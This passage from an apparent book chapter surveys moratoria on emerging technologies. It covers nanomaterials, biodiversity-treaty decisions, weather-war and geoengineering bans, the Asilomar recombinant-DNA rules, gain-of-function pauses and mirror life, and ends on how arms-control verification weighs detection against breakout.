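The campaigners who asked governments to halt nanotechnology in 2002 worried more about sunscreens, paints and food, and the companies that made them, than about military uses. Environmental groups have also sought moratoria on sterile seeds, ocean experiments, engineered wildlife and attempts to cool the planet. Governments agreed to several of these, at least formally.

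### Why environmental groups would wait

Most of these campaigns rest on the precautionary principle, the rule that possible serious harm justifies protective action before anyone has proved it. Governments accepted a mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection where damage may be serious or irreversible. Many environmental groups go further and want developers to prove that products are safe before selling them. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that bans can also do serious harm, so a strict version of the principle would forbid bans too. For example, malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, and a ban on engineered mosquitoes might allow those deaths to continue for longer.

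The principle makes most sense when a release is irreversible. Suppose an engineered insect has a 95 percent chance of bringing 10 units of benefit a year for 20 years, and a 5 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm a year. If nobody can recall the insect, releasing it now is worth 90 units on average (190 of benefit minus 100 of harm). If two years of study would show which case is true, waiting is worth 171, because people would then release the insect only if it is safe. But if people could recall the insect after two bad years, releasing it at once would be worth 180, which is more than waiting. The case for a moratorium therefore depends on whether a release is permanent and whether anyone learns something during the delay.

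Many of the groups also object to who owns a technology, and safety studies can't settle that objection. Farmers who have to buy new seed every year from one company lose their independence even if the seed is harmless.

An environmental moratorium should be easier to keep than an arms control agreement. A country that refuses a new seed or sunscreen may lose some business, but it is in no danger from a neighbour that accepts it.

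### The campaign against new nanomaterials

The ETC Group, a small organisation based in Canada, tracks new technologies and corporate power. In 2002, after reports that nanoparticles could enter living cells, it called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. It repeated the call in January 2003 in an 80-page report, *The Big Down*. In the report's press release, the group's director, Pat Mooney, complained that the technology was developing in "an almost-total political and regulatory vacuum".

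Mooney's concern was reasonable. Regulators saw no need to examine many nanomaterials because they were smaller versions of familiar substances. Titanium dioxide, for example, is a white pigment in paint, but sunscreen makers grind it so finely that it becomes transparent. If size can change how a substance looks, it might also change what the substance does inside a body. The economic forecasts were less accurate. One of Mooney's colleagues predicted that whoever controlled the technology would be "the ruling force in the world economy" by 2015.

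The ETC Group also proposed an International Convention for the Evaluation of New Technologies. Governments would follow each important technology from discovery to sale and judge its effects on jobs, culture and the distribution of wealth as well as on health and nature. They would decide together through the United Nations, with the public taking part early, so that companies and their scientists could not decide alone. The proposal addressed the Collingridge dilemma by starting the evaluation while a technology was still easy to change. But the treaty would have covered every field, and delegates would have had to agree on what counted as a fair distribution of wealth. Governments never negotiated it, and at the Rio+20 summit in 2012 they only recognised the importance of being able to assess new technologies.

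Greenpeace co-hosted a conference on nanotechnology with the ETC Group in June 2003 but took a different position from the group. A report Greenpeace commissioned that year concluded that a moratorium on nanotechnology research would be impractical and probably damaging. Greenpeace concentrated on who set the research agenda, and in 2005 it helped run a citizens' jury on nanotechnology in Britain.

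The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which wanted an international administrator for molecular manufacturing, replied to the ETC Group that a halt would be dangerous because it would leave the field to less responsible people. Bill Joy's critics had made much the same argument, and it was stronger against his proposal than against the ETC Group's. A moratorium on selling new nanoparticles would have left laboratories free to work, and a country that sold them anyway would not have gained a decisive weapon.

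European regulators took precautions against nanomaterials one product at a time, mostly after the products were on sale, rather than imposing a moratorium. Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reported in 2004 that they saw no case for halting production, but they wanted regulators to treat nanoparticles as new substances and advised against deliberately releasing loose ones into the environment until more was known. In 2009 the European Union required cosmetics companies to list nanomaterials on their labels. In 2022 it banned titanium dioxide as a food colouring because its food safety agency could not rule out that the particles, some of them nano-sized, damaged DNA.

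### Four decisions on biodiversity

The campaigners had more success under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty with 196 members. (The United States never ratified it.) The members' conferences adopted four decisions that people often call moratoria:

| Technology | What governments agreed | Exceptions | Key verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sterile seeds (2000) | No field tests until scientific data justify them, and no commercial use until assessments show it to be safe and beneficial | None | "Recommends" |
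| Ocean fertilisation (2008) | None until there is an adequate scientific basis and a global system of control | Small scientific studies in coastal waters, with no sale of carbon credits | "Requests" members and "urges" others |
| Geoengineering (2010) | Nothing that may affect biodiversity until there is an adequate scientific basis and governments have considered the risks | Small scientific studies in a controlled setting | "Invites" governments to consider it |
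| Gene drives (2018) | Consider a release only after a case-by-case risk assessment, with safeguards and, where appropriate, the consent of local people | Not a halt, so none needed | "Calls upon" |

None of the verbs used in these decisions creates a binding duty, and the treaty has no penalty for ignoring them. A government can make a decision binding through its own laws, as India and Brazil did by outlawing sterile seeds.

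The seeds were based on a 1998 patent held by the US Department of Agriculture and Delta and Pine Land, a cotton-seed company. Crops grown from them would produce seeds that could not germinate, so farmers could not save any for the next year. The ETC Group, then called RAFI, named the invention "Terminator". Monsanto, which was trying to buy Delta and Pine Land, promised in October 1999 not to sell sterile seeds, seven months before the conference made its recommendation. No company has sold any since. The campaign against the seeds deserves more of the credit than the conference's decision. Sterile seeds were also easier to give up because seed companies could already bring farmers back each year through patents, contracts and hybrids, whose seeds grow poorly the second time.

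The ocean decision met more resistance. Plankton in some seas lack iron, and adding it from a ship can produce a bloom that removes carbon dioxide from the air. Several companies hoped to sell carbon credits for this removal. The exception for coastal waters was odd, because the water that lacks iron is mostly far from land. In early 2009 a German and Indian expedition fertilised about 300 square kilometres of the Southern Ocean, far from any coast. Germany's environment ministry asked for a halt, but its research ministry let the work go ahead after a review. Small animals ate much of the bloom, and little carbon sank.

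In 2012 a company owned by a Haida village went much further, putting about 100 tonnes of iron compounds into the Pacific off western Canada, hoping to revive salmon and sell carbon credits. Canadian officials learned of it early enough to object but too late to stop it, and they searched the company's offices the next year. In 2013 the members of the London Protocol, a treaty on dumping at sea, agreed to an amendment that would make the limits binding. By 2025 too few members had ratified the amendment for it to take effect.

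### Gene drives and engineered wildlife

The argument from irreversibility applies more strongly to gene drives than to any of the other technologies. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to half its offspring, but an engineered drive copies itself so that nearly all of them inherit it. If the drive is perfect and does not harm its carriers, the share of gene copies that lack it is squared in every generation. A drive that starts at 1 percent reaches 47 percent after six generations and more than 99 percent after nine, which for mosquitoes takes less than a year. Real drives are less efficient because some target sites become resistant, but a release in one country could still alter a species in a neighbouring country, whatever that country had decided.

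More than 160 organisations asked for a moratorium on gene drives in 2016. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Biosafety in Danger* (2018), the Gates Foundation, which supported the research, paid a lobbying firm $1.6 million to recruit people to argue against a moratorium in a 2017 online consultation. The 2018 decision urged precaution but allowed any government that had done its assessments to proceed, so both sides could claim partial success.

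Nobody is known to have released an engineered gene drive into the wild. That is mainly because the developers are not ready. The best-known project, Target Malaria, had released only modified mosquitoes without a gene drive in Burkina Faso when the country's military government shut it down in August 2025. The government acted more for domestic reasons than because of the convention.

Two months later, the debate continued in Abu Dhabi at the congress of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and conservation groups. Members voted on two competing motions, neither of which would bind governments. Motion 133 sought a moratorium on genetic interventions in natural ecosystems, and Motion 087 sought a general policy on synthetic biology, the design or redesign of living things, according to News Ghana's *IUCN Adopts Science-Based Policy on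 Synthetic Biology for Conservation* (2025). The moratorium lost by one vote. The policy, which calls for judging each case separately, then passed with 88 percent, according to Truthdig's *Conservationists Endorse the Age of Synthetic Biology*.

The conservationists disagreed about what caution required. Susan Lieberman of the Wildlife Conservation Society said the moratorium would have blocked tools that could protect both people and wildlife. Scientists in Hawaii, for instance, are studying gene drives in the laboratory as a way to stop mosquitoes from giving malaria to endangered birds. More than 100 scientists and policy experts replied in an open letter that no robust framework could guarantee that a release would do no ecological harm. No framework could guarantee that for any release, though, and Hawaii may lose the birds if nothing is done.

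By 2026 the members of the biodiversity convention were no longer close to a moratorium. Their scientific advisers sent the October conference in Yerevan a draft decision, *Synthetic biology* (Convention on Biological Diversity, 2026), that did not include one. Delegates still disputed its paragraph on precaution, including whether to "remind" or "urge" governments to be careful. They also disagreed about whether to appoint a new expert group to assess synthetic biology. *CBD* (Sirinathsinghji and Lim, 2026), an account for the advocacy group Third World Network, lists Egypt, South Africa and Tanzania among the supporters of a new group, and Argentina, Panama and Zimbabwe among its opponents.

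Rich countries were also split. The European Union and Japan broadly supported the new group, while Australia and New Zealand wanted to end the process. Some of the opposition was about money. Down To Earth's *Amid concurrence and disagreement over various issues, SBSTTA28 ends in Nairobi* (2026) reports that several countries would rather spend the convention's limited funds on training and access to technology, since a few rich countries and companies hold most of the patents. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *CBD SBSTTA-28* (2026) also asked for help developing the technologies instead of further assessments.

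The Yerevan conference closed on 31 October 2026 with nearly 50 decisions. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) lists synthetic biology and the risk assessment of modified organisms among their subjects, but does not give the terms delegates agreed. Even the regular monitoring of new developments that members had called for in 2018 had become contentious. Third World Network points out that the members' 2024 decision did not explicitly continue it. The case for waiting depends on such assessment, because a moratorium without it only delays the technology.

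### The treaty against weather war

The Environmental Modification Convention, the one environmental ban in this group with the full force of a treaty, came out of the Vietnam War. Between 1967 and 1972, American aircraft flew more than 2,600 cloud-seeding missions over Southeast Asia, trying to prolong the rains and wash out North Vietnamese supply routes. Journalists exposed the operation, and the Senate held hearings. The United States and the Soviet Union then submitted identical drafts of the treaty, which opened for signature in May 1977.

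Members promise not to attack one another by deliberately manipulating natural processes if the effects would be "widespread, long-lasting or severe". The negotiators took "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" to mean months, or about a season. Any one of the three is enough, whereas a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions prohibits damage to nature in war only if it is widespread, long-term and severe.

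The treaty covers only hostile use. A country may study weather modification, keep the equipment and seed clouds over its own farms. As under the Biological Weapons Convention, members can complain to the Security Council, but there are no inspections. Fewer than 80 states have joined, including the United States, Russia and China.

No member has ever brought a formal complaint under the treaty. The closest it came to a test was in 1991, when retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells. Iraq had signed the treaty without ratifying it, and lawyers doubted that burning oil counted as manipulating a natural process. The treaty has otherwise faced little strain, since nobody knows how to direct a storm. Even the American operation had little measurable effect on rainfall. Peace groups and environmental groups could both support the ban, and generals had little reason to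 resist it.

### The campaign against dimming the sun

Solar geoengineering may be a harder test. The usual proposal is to spread sulphur particles in the upper atmosphere, where they would reflect a little sunlight and cool the Earth. It might be cheap enough for one large country to do alone. A neighbour whose monsoon then failed would have reason to blame that country, whether or not the particles caused the failure. The 1977 treaty would not prohibit the spraying, because its purpose would be peaceful.

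In January 2022 a group of academics led by the political scientist Frank Biermann called for an international non-use agreement on solar geoengineering. Governments would promise not to deploy the technology, fund its development, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents on it or support it in international bodies. This is stricter than the biodiversity decision of 2010, which permits small studies. More than 500 academics have since signed. They argue that no fair body exists to decide the world's temperature, and that the hope of a cheap remedy would weaken efforts to cut emissions. African environment ministers endorsed a non-use mechanism in 2023. The following year Switzerland asked the UN Environment Assembly to set up an expert group on solar geoengineering, but withdrew the proposal when governments could not agree on it.

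Other scientists think the campaign would block research that people need. In 2023 more than 60 of them, including the climate scientist James Hansen, signed an open letter supporting research, though not deployment. They argue that if warming becomes severe, some government may try the technology anyway, and it would be better to know the dangers first. A ban on public funding could also leave the work to private companies.

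Biermann's side reasonably answers that a small experiment cannot show what years of cooling would do to the monsoon, and that only something close to full deployment could. But laboratory work, models and small releases can still answer narrower questions, such as how the particles affect the ozone layer, and a bad enough result would be a good argument for the ban. The risk of getting stuck with the technology also grows with time. The particles fall out of the air within a couple of years, so a short trial is fairly easy to end. If the world stopped suddenly after decades of heavy use, the warming they had masked would return quickly.

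### Obedience or lack of interest?

A moratorium has restrained only those who wanted to go ahead, were able to, and stopped because of it. Few of these cases meet that test. Monsanto gave up sterile seeds before governments asked it to, and gene drives for wild mosquitoes are not ready to use. Companies did want to sell nanomaterials, but governments refused to impose a moratorium on these materials.

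The best evidence that moratoria have discouraged research comes from ocean science. Scientists ran about a dozen iron experiments in the open sea between 1993 and 2009, and then none for more than a decade, although some wanted to continue. They stopped partly because the results were disappointing, and partly because of the public row over the 2009 expedition and the legal uncertainty that followed. Something similar happened to a Harvard team that planned to fly a research balloon over northern Sweden in 2021. The first flight would have released nothing, and the project was small enough to fit the 2010 exception, but it was called off after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people of the region.

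The Haida company was less easily deterred, and so was Make Sunsets, an American start-up that sells "cooling credits" and began releasing balloons filled with sulphur dioxide in Mexico in 2022. After Mexico announced that it would ban such experiments, the company continued them in the United States. Non-binding decisions seem to work best on people who depend on grants, permits and their reputations. These tend to be the researchers most willing to publish their findings, so a moratorium can stop careful experiments without preventing careless ones.

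Demand for some of these technologies is now growing. In 2025 Stardust, an Israeli-American company, raised $60 million to develop particles for solar geoengineering, and a British government agency began funding research that includes small outdoor experiments. Stardust says it would deploy its particles only for governments, so the 2010 decision will matter if a government wants to buy them.

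## Can scientists restrain their own field?

Governments and environmental groups pressed academics to stop ocean and climate experiments. In three fields of biology, academics themselves called for restraint. They put off some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, paused work on more transmissible strains of bird flu in 2012, and in 2024 urged one another never to build mirror-image bacteria.

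### The letter of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned to object that the bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer published a simple way to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Many laboratories could soon make this combined DNA, called recombinant DNA.

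Berg, Cohen, Boyer and eight colleagues published a letter in Science in July 1974, asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They had no evidence of harm and wanted time to estimate the risk. The letter had no legal force, but no one is known to have violated it. The letter was hard to dismiss because several signatories were giving up experiments they were better placed than anyone to do.

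About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should follow. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that became stricter as the expected danger grew:

| Level of risk | Expected danger | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Well understood and very small | Lab coats, no eating in the laboratory |
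| Low | A new organism, but probably no more harmful than its parent | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that produces spray |
| Moderate | A significant chance of causing disease or ecological damage | Gloves, air pressure kept lower than outside |
| High | Possibly severe | Airlocks, showers, filtered exhaust air |

For the riskier experiments, scientists would also use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They continued to defer a few experiments, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

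The weakened bacteria helped end the halt because they offered protection even when somebody made a mistake. Lawyers at the meeting had also warned the scientists that they could be liable for accidents, and that others would regulate them if they did not regulate themselves. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, made the levels binding on anyone it funded. The NIH began relaxing these rules within a few years, as experiments and experience suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated.

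Those rules have lasted for nearly half a century. In August 2026, NIH proposed replacing them with a policy that covers all biohazards and requires less paperwork for low-risk research, according to its *Request for Comment* (2026). The current rules apply to work with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA. The new ones would also cover natural germs that cause human disease.

### What Asilomar left out

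The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda. This made agreement easier but limited the meeting to the risk of accidents. Soviet biologists attended while their government was secretly expanding its germ weapons programme. Discussing weapons would hardly have stopped that programme, but it might have alerted other biologists that their methods could be used to make them.

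Critics also objected that the people who wanted to do the experiments had written the rules. "They were making public policy. And they were making it in private," said Senator Edward Kennedy.

In 1976, Harvard University planned a new laboratory for recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city council halted the riskier work for several months and appointed a board of residents, none of them molecular biologists, to study it. After more than 100 hours of meetings, the board recommended letting the research go ahead with a few precautions beyond the NIH rules. This is only one case, but it counts against the fear that ordinary people would have banned the research.

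### The pauses on pathogen research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Most of it is harmless, but the controversy is about work that could make a pathogen more dangerous to people. By late 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made H5N1 bird flu able to spread through the air between ferrets. The natural virus rarely passes between people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. An American advisory board asked the journals publishing the work to leave out details of the experiments.

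In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause. They had already done the experiments that caused the alarm, and they wanted time to explain the benefits. The advisory board changed its mind in March, and both papers appeared in full that summer. The researchers did not lift the pause until January 2013, and those with American funding still had to wait for new rules. The pause gave governments time to write rules, but it did not settle whether the work was worth the risk.

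The two sides disagreed widely about the size of that risk. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory had a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier replied that his laboratory would start one less than once in billions of years. Lipsitch and Inglesby had based their estimate on the general accident record of high-security laboratories, while Fouchier counted the extra precautions in his own. His figure is hard to believe because it assumes that several safeguards would fail independently, and a careless laboratory may neglect all of them at once.

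In October 2014, after a series of accidents in federal laboratories, the American government stopped new funding for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous, and asked privately funded researchers to stop voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects, 10 of which NIH later exempted. It ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for such proposals. In 2018 reviewers approved bird-flu projects by both Kawaoka and Fouchier. The public learned of the approvals only the next year, from a reporter.

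President Trump suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in an executive order on 5 May 2025. The government was due to introduce stricter oversight the next day, and universities had already made plans to comply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order called for a replacement policy within 120 days, but the new policy appeared more than ten months late, in July 2026.

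The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven results, such as making an agent more transmissible or reviving an extinct one. It bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of them and could seriously harm society. If such a result is possible but the risk is not substantial, an independent board must first confirm that the project falls outside the ban. The researchers themselves make the initial judgment in writing, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the projects they declare harmless. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal research money for up to five years.

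Earlier rules relied mainly on lists of pathogens and experiments. The new policy is based instead on the possible results of research, and it requires researchers who unexpectedly get a dangerous result, as the Australian mousepox team did, to stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. This approach makes the policy vaguer, and even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear that the wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The American Society for Microbiology objected that the ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the country should invest in safer laboratories and training instead. But the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson welcomed the policy in *New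 USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* and noted that it rules out experiments like those of Fouchier and Kawaoka. It would also rule out federal funding to reconstruct the 1918 flu virus.

The policy does not ban privately funded research. Universities that take federal life-sciences money must look for such work on their premises and report it, but companies that receive no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review committees.

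### The warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands. All known life makes its proteins from "left-handed" building blocks and its DNA from "right-handed" ones. A mirror organism would use the opposite form of every such molecule. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse all the molecules at once, but scientists might eventually build one.

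In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a team that hoped to make mirror cells, and Chinese and European funders supported related work, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026). A 1992 letter in *Science* had warned that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life. Few people followed up on the warning until the scientists trying to make mirror cells began talking to immunologists and ecologists.

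In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that most of them had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could be a major danger. Some had hoped to create such bacteria. The biologist Kate Adamala had already halted her own work on mirror cells, ZME Science reports.

Their argument rests on the fact that living things recognise one another's molecules by shape. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system normally clears them. It might largely fail to notice mirror bacteria, which could then multiply unchecked. Plants and other animals might be just as vulnerable. Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many predators might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria could use fewer nutrients, but some nutrients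 have no handedness and would feed them as well as they feed ordinary bacteria. The group could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including people.

They did not think containment would solve the problem. Scientists could make mirror bacteria depend on an artificial "vitamin", as the Foresight Guidelines proposed for nanomachines. But accidents or evolution might defeat this safeguard, and once a contained version existed, somebody else could remove its safeguards fairly easily. Mirror antibiotics might protect some patients, but nobody could treat every forest and ocean with them.

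Adamala and colleagues tried to stop the organism without stopping the field:

| Work | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Projects that aim to create a mirror organism, even a contained one | Do not allow or fund |
| A full mirror genome, or enough mirror proteins to build a cell | Prevent |
| Purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA and RNA | Consider monitoring |
| Mirror molecules for drugs and research | Continue without new restrictions |
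| Synthetic cells of normal handedness | Continue in most cases |
| Tests of how immune systems react to mirror molecules | Consider, in the open and without making mirror bacteria |

### Objections to the warning

Nobody has seen a mirror bacterium, so the argument relies on extrapolation. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on one, but the evidence on immunity is less certain. Some sugars that help the immune system distinguish the body's own cells from foreign ones already vary in handedness between species. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert who supports a moratorium, told Ireland that testing the immune response should come next and should not be hard. Such tests would use only mirror molecules, so scientists could learn about this danger without creating it, which is rarely possible and which they cannot do as safely for the ecological claims.

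Another objection concerns medicine. The body breaks down mirror molecules slowly, which can make them good drugs, and more than 20 approved medicines contain at least one mirror-image building block. The UK government's *Mirror life*, a note on a meeting of experts in January 2025, separates work on such molecules from work on organisms. But chemists cannot yet make some promising mirror molecules in bulk, and the note identifies mass production as a key motive for building a mirror organism. Adamala and colleagues reply that there are other ways to make these molecules. Even if those ways are expensive, cheaper drugs would be a poor reason to accept a risk of this size.

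The most practical dispute is about the mirror ribosome. A ribosome is the machine in a cell that makes proteins, and a mirror version could make mirror drugs in a test tube, without living cells. It would also be a major step towards a mirror organism. Fady would prefer that nobody built one, but could accept it if it were never put in a cell. The UK note suggests limiting the length of mirror DNA, so that researchers could make short strands for medicine but not a whole genome. Like Altmann's size limits on robots, this limit has the advantage of being measurable.

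### What had been decided by late 2026

Biologists returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 conference. A statement signed there said that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. Science's reporter found that no one at the meeting argued that the benefits outweighed the risks, according to slides shown at the National Academies. Further conferences followed in Paris, Washington and Singapore.

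Several American funders have since ruled out funding work aimed at creating mirror life. Britain's main public funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in *Mirror Life*, proposed a global forum to set "red lines" before anyone can build such an organism. The American policy of July 2026 went furthest. In a footnote, it classifies the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, which cannot receive federal money.

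An organiser of the Singapore meeting notes in The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* that no binding international ban exists and that most of these decisions do not apply to private funding. The *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, an international group convened by the Carnegie Endowment, is preparing recommendations for governments. One of its four chairs heads a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Shenzhen. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a study for the research institute RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue that the United States should work with China from the start. According to a summary by Homeland Security News Wire, they argue that secrecy or an agreement among allies alone could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent.

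### What helps restraint and what defeats it

A voluntary halt fails if even one laboratory breaks it. If each of 10 laboratories has a 2 percent chance of going ahead, the chance that all of them hold back is 82 percent. With 200 such laboratories, it is less than 2 percent. Bostrom and two colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. When any one person can act for everyone, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about the risk. The mirror-life field is so small that Adamala could say virtually everyone interested in building mirror cells had agreed not to, as quoted in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*.

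Shared funders help a field restrain itself because fewer people have to agree to it. Two hundred laboratories that all need money from the same agency cannot easily go ahead if it refuses. The agency can also demand records and punish violations, which colleagues cannot. This explains why the Asilomar rules lasted so much longer than the 1974 letter, and why gaps appeared where researchers had other funding.

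Commercial reward quickly weakened restraint. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976, less than two years after signing the letter, to make drugs with recombinant DNA. The NIH rules did not bind companies, though most said they would follow them. Insulin could be very profitable, and in 1977 a university team in San Francisco was racing rivals at Harvard to copy the rat gene for it. The team's members were respected scientists who knew the rules, but they used a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. They then destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

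Secret military research also escapes a check on academics, who normally compete for credit and would have to publish, revealing that they had broken a moratorium, to receive any. The prospect of exposure also failed to deter the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth, although an international summit had called such attempts irresponsible three years earlier. Several American scientists had known of his plans and had not made them public. Bill Joy had wanted scientists to report one another's violations, but they are reluctant to do so even when a violation is plain.

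When tools are cheap, more people have to agree to restraint. In 2016, during the American funding pause, a Canadian team rebuilt the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA. A drug company paid for the DNA, which cost about $100,000. The pause did not apply because the work was done in another country, with private money, on a virus that was not on the pause's list.

Mirror life is still far more difficult than that. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) estimates that it is ten to 30 years away. Restraint is easier because no scientist could build a mirror organism soon and no company needs one. But scientists have agreed to avoid the goal while continuing with most of the steps towards it. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota, where Adamala works, reported a synthetic cell of normal handedness that could grow, copy its genome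 and divide for a few generations. The cell is not fully alive and poses none of the dangers of mirror life, but work of this kind leaves less to do for anyone who wants to build a mirror cell, and AI may speed up such work. The agreement will be harder to keep if a mirror organism is ever one experiment away and a drug company has a use for it.

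## How can restraint be verified?

The biologists who gave up mirror life can mostly rely on one another, but governments that fear each other want better evidence. No inspector can search a whole country, so nobody can prove that a rival has no secret weapons programme. Verification therefore depends on detecting a violation before the violator achieves breakout, which means building the banned capability before others can respond.

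### Detection against breakout

Suppose inspectors and spies together have a 30 percent chance each year of discovering a secret project. A project that takes three years would then go undiscovered 34 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If other governments need a year to respond before the project is finished, they must discover it within the first two years, and they would fail to do so 49 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7).

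Shorter projects are much harder to catch. A six-month project escapes detection 84 percent of the time. If the inspectors doubled their yearly chance of detecting a project to 60 percent, the three-year project would escape only 6 percent of the time, but the six-month one would still escape 63 percent of the time. An agreement that slows breakout, for example by requiring countries to destroy factories as well as weapons, may therefore do more good than extra inspectors. The figures probably also overstate the inspectors' chances, because they are based on the same chance of detection every year, and a government that has hidden a project for two years is probably good at hiding it.

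The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, bases its detection targets on how long the material would take to turn into a bomb. It aims to notice within a month if plutonium or highly enriched uranium goes missing, and within a year if low-enriched uranium does, because that takes much longer to turn into a bomb. These targets only help with material that inspectors know about. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) notes that the agency largely missed Iraq's extensive secret programme before 1991 because inspectors concentrated on declared sites. Governments then gave the agency wider powers in countries that consent to them.

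According to Allison and Herzog, detection tends to improve in bursts after a crisis, while tools that help a country hide a programme, such as 3-D printing and AI, improve steadily because companies develop them for other purposes. Their model of this race uses invented numbers, so it can't predict when concealment might overtake detection.

### What inspectors learn by accident

Rivals would hardly need to trust each other if inspectors could make all cheating visible, but governments usually refuse more inspection. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that inspection has to reveal enough to assure a rival that it would catch a violation, but not so much that the rival gains a serious military advantage. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions, and the two sides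 keep arming even though both would be better off with a deal.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspectors. The United States was trying to get Saddam Hussein overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The inspectors wanted to search palaces where Saddam lived and question the security office that guarded him, since the same office had hidden the weapons programmes. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he still had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003. Official investigators thought Saddam had also wanted Iran to believe he was still armed. Coe and Vaynman reject that explanation, though he could have wanted both to protect himself and to mislead Iran.

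Governments may resist inspection because it would expose a weakness. Between the world wars, France wanted inspectors to check any limits on armies and air forces, because Germany could quickly convert airliner factories to make bombers. Britain objected, partly because inspectors would discover how few military supplies it had. The head of its navy worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", which might have led France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it. The limits governments did agree on were for battleships, which they could check without inspectors.

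Careful design can sometimes allow inspectors to verify a ban without exposing other secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept such visits to its own factories. The 1987 treaty instead gave each side's inspectors continuous access to one missile plant. A sensor at the exit showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles.

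Coe and Vaynman's argument better explains cases in which both sides wanted a limit than cases in which one side did not. In 1986 the Soviet Union offered to let inspectors verify a halt to nuclear tests, but the United States refused because it wanted to keep testing.

Dual-use technology makes the trade-off worse. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that inspectors have to look more closely when the military and civilian versions of a technology look alike. If the technology is also spread through many industries and military units, a closer look exposes more unrelated secrets. Battleships are easy to control because they have neither property, while germs and AI are difficult because they have both. The same chips, for example, can train a customer-service program or one that plans cyberattacks.

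### How much inspection governments have accepted

The test-ban talks of 1963 came close to agreement, with the dispute narrowed to how many on-site inspections to allow each year. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts that Khrushchev offered three and Washington wanted seven. Inspectors would have to visit the site of a suspicious tremor because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

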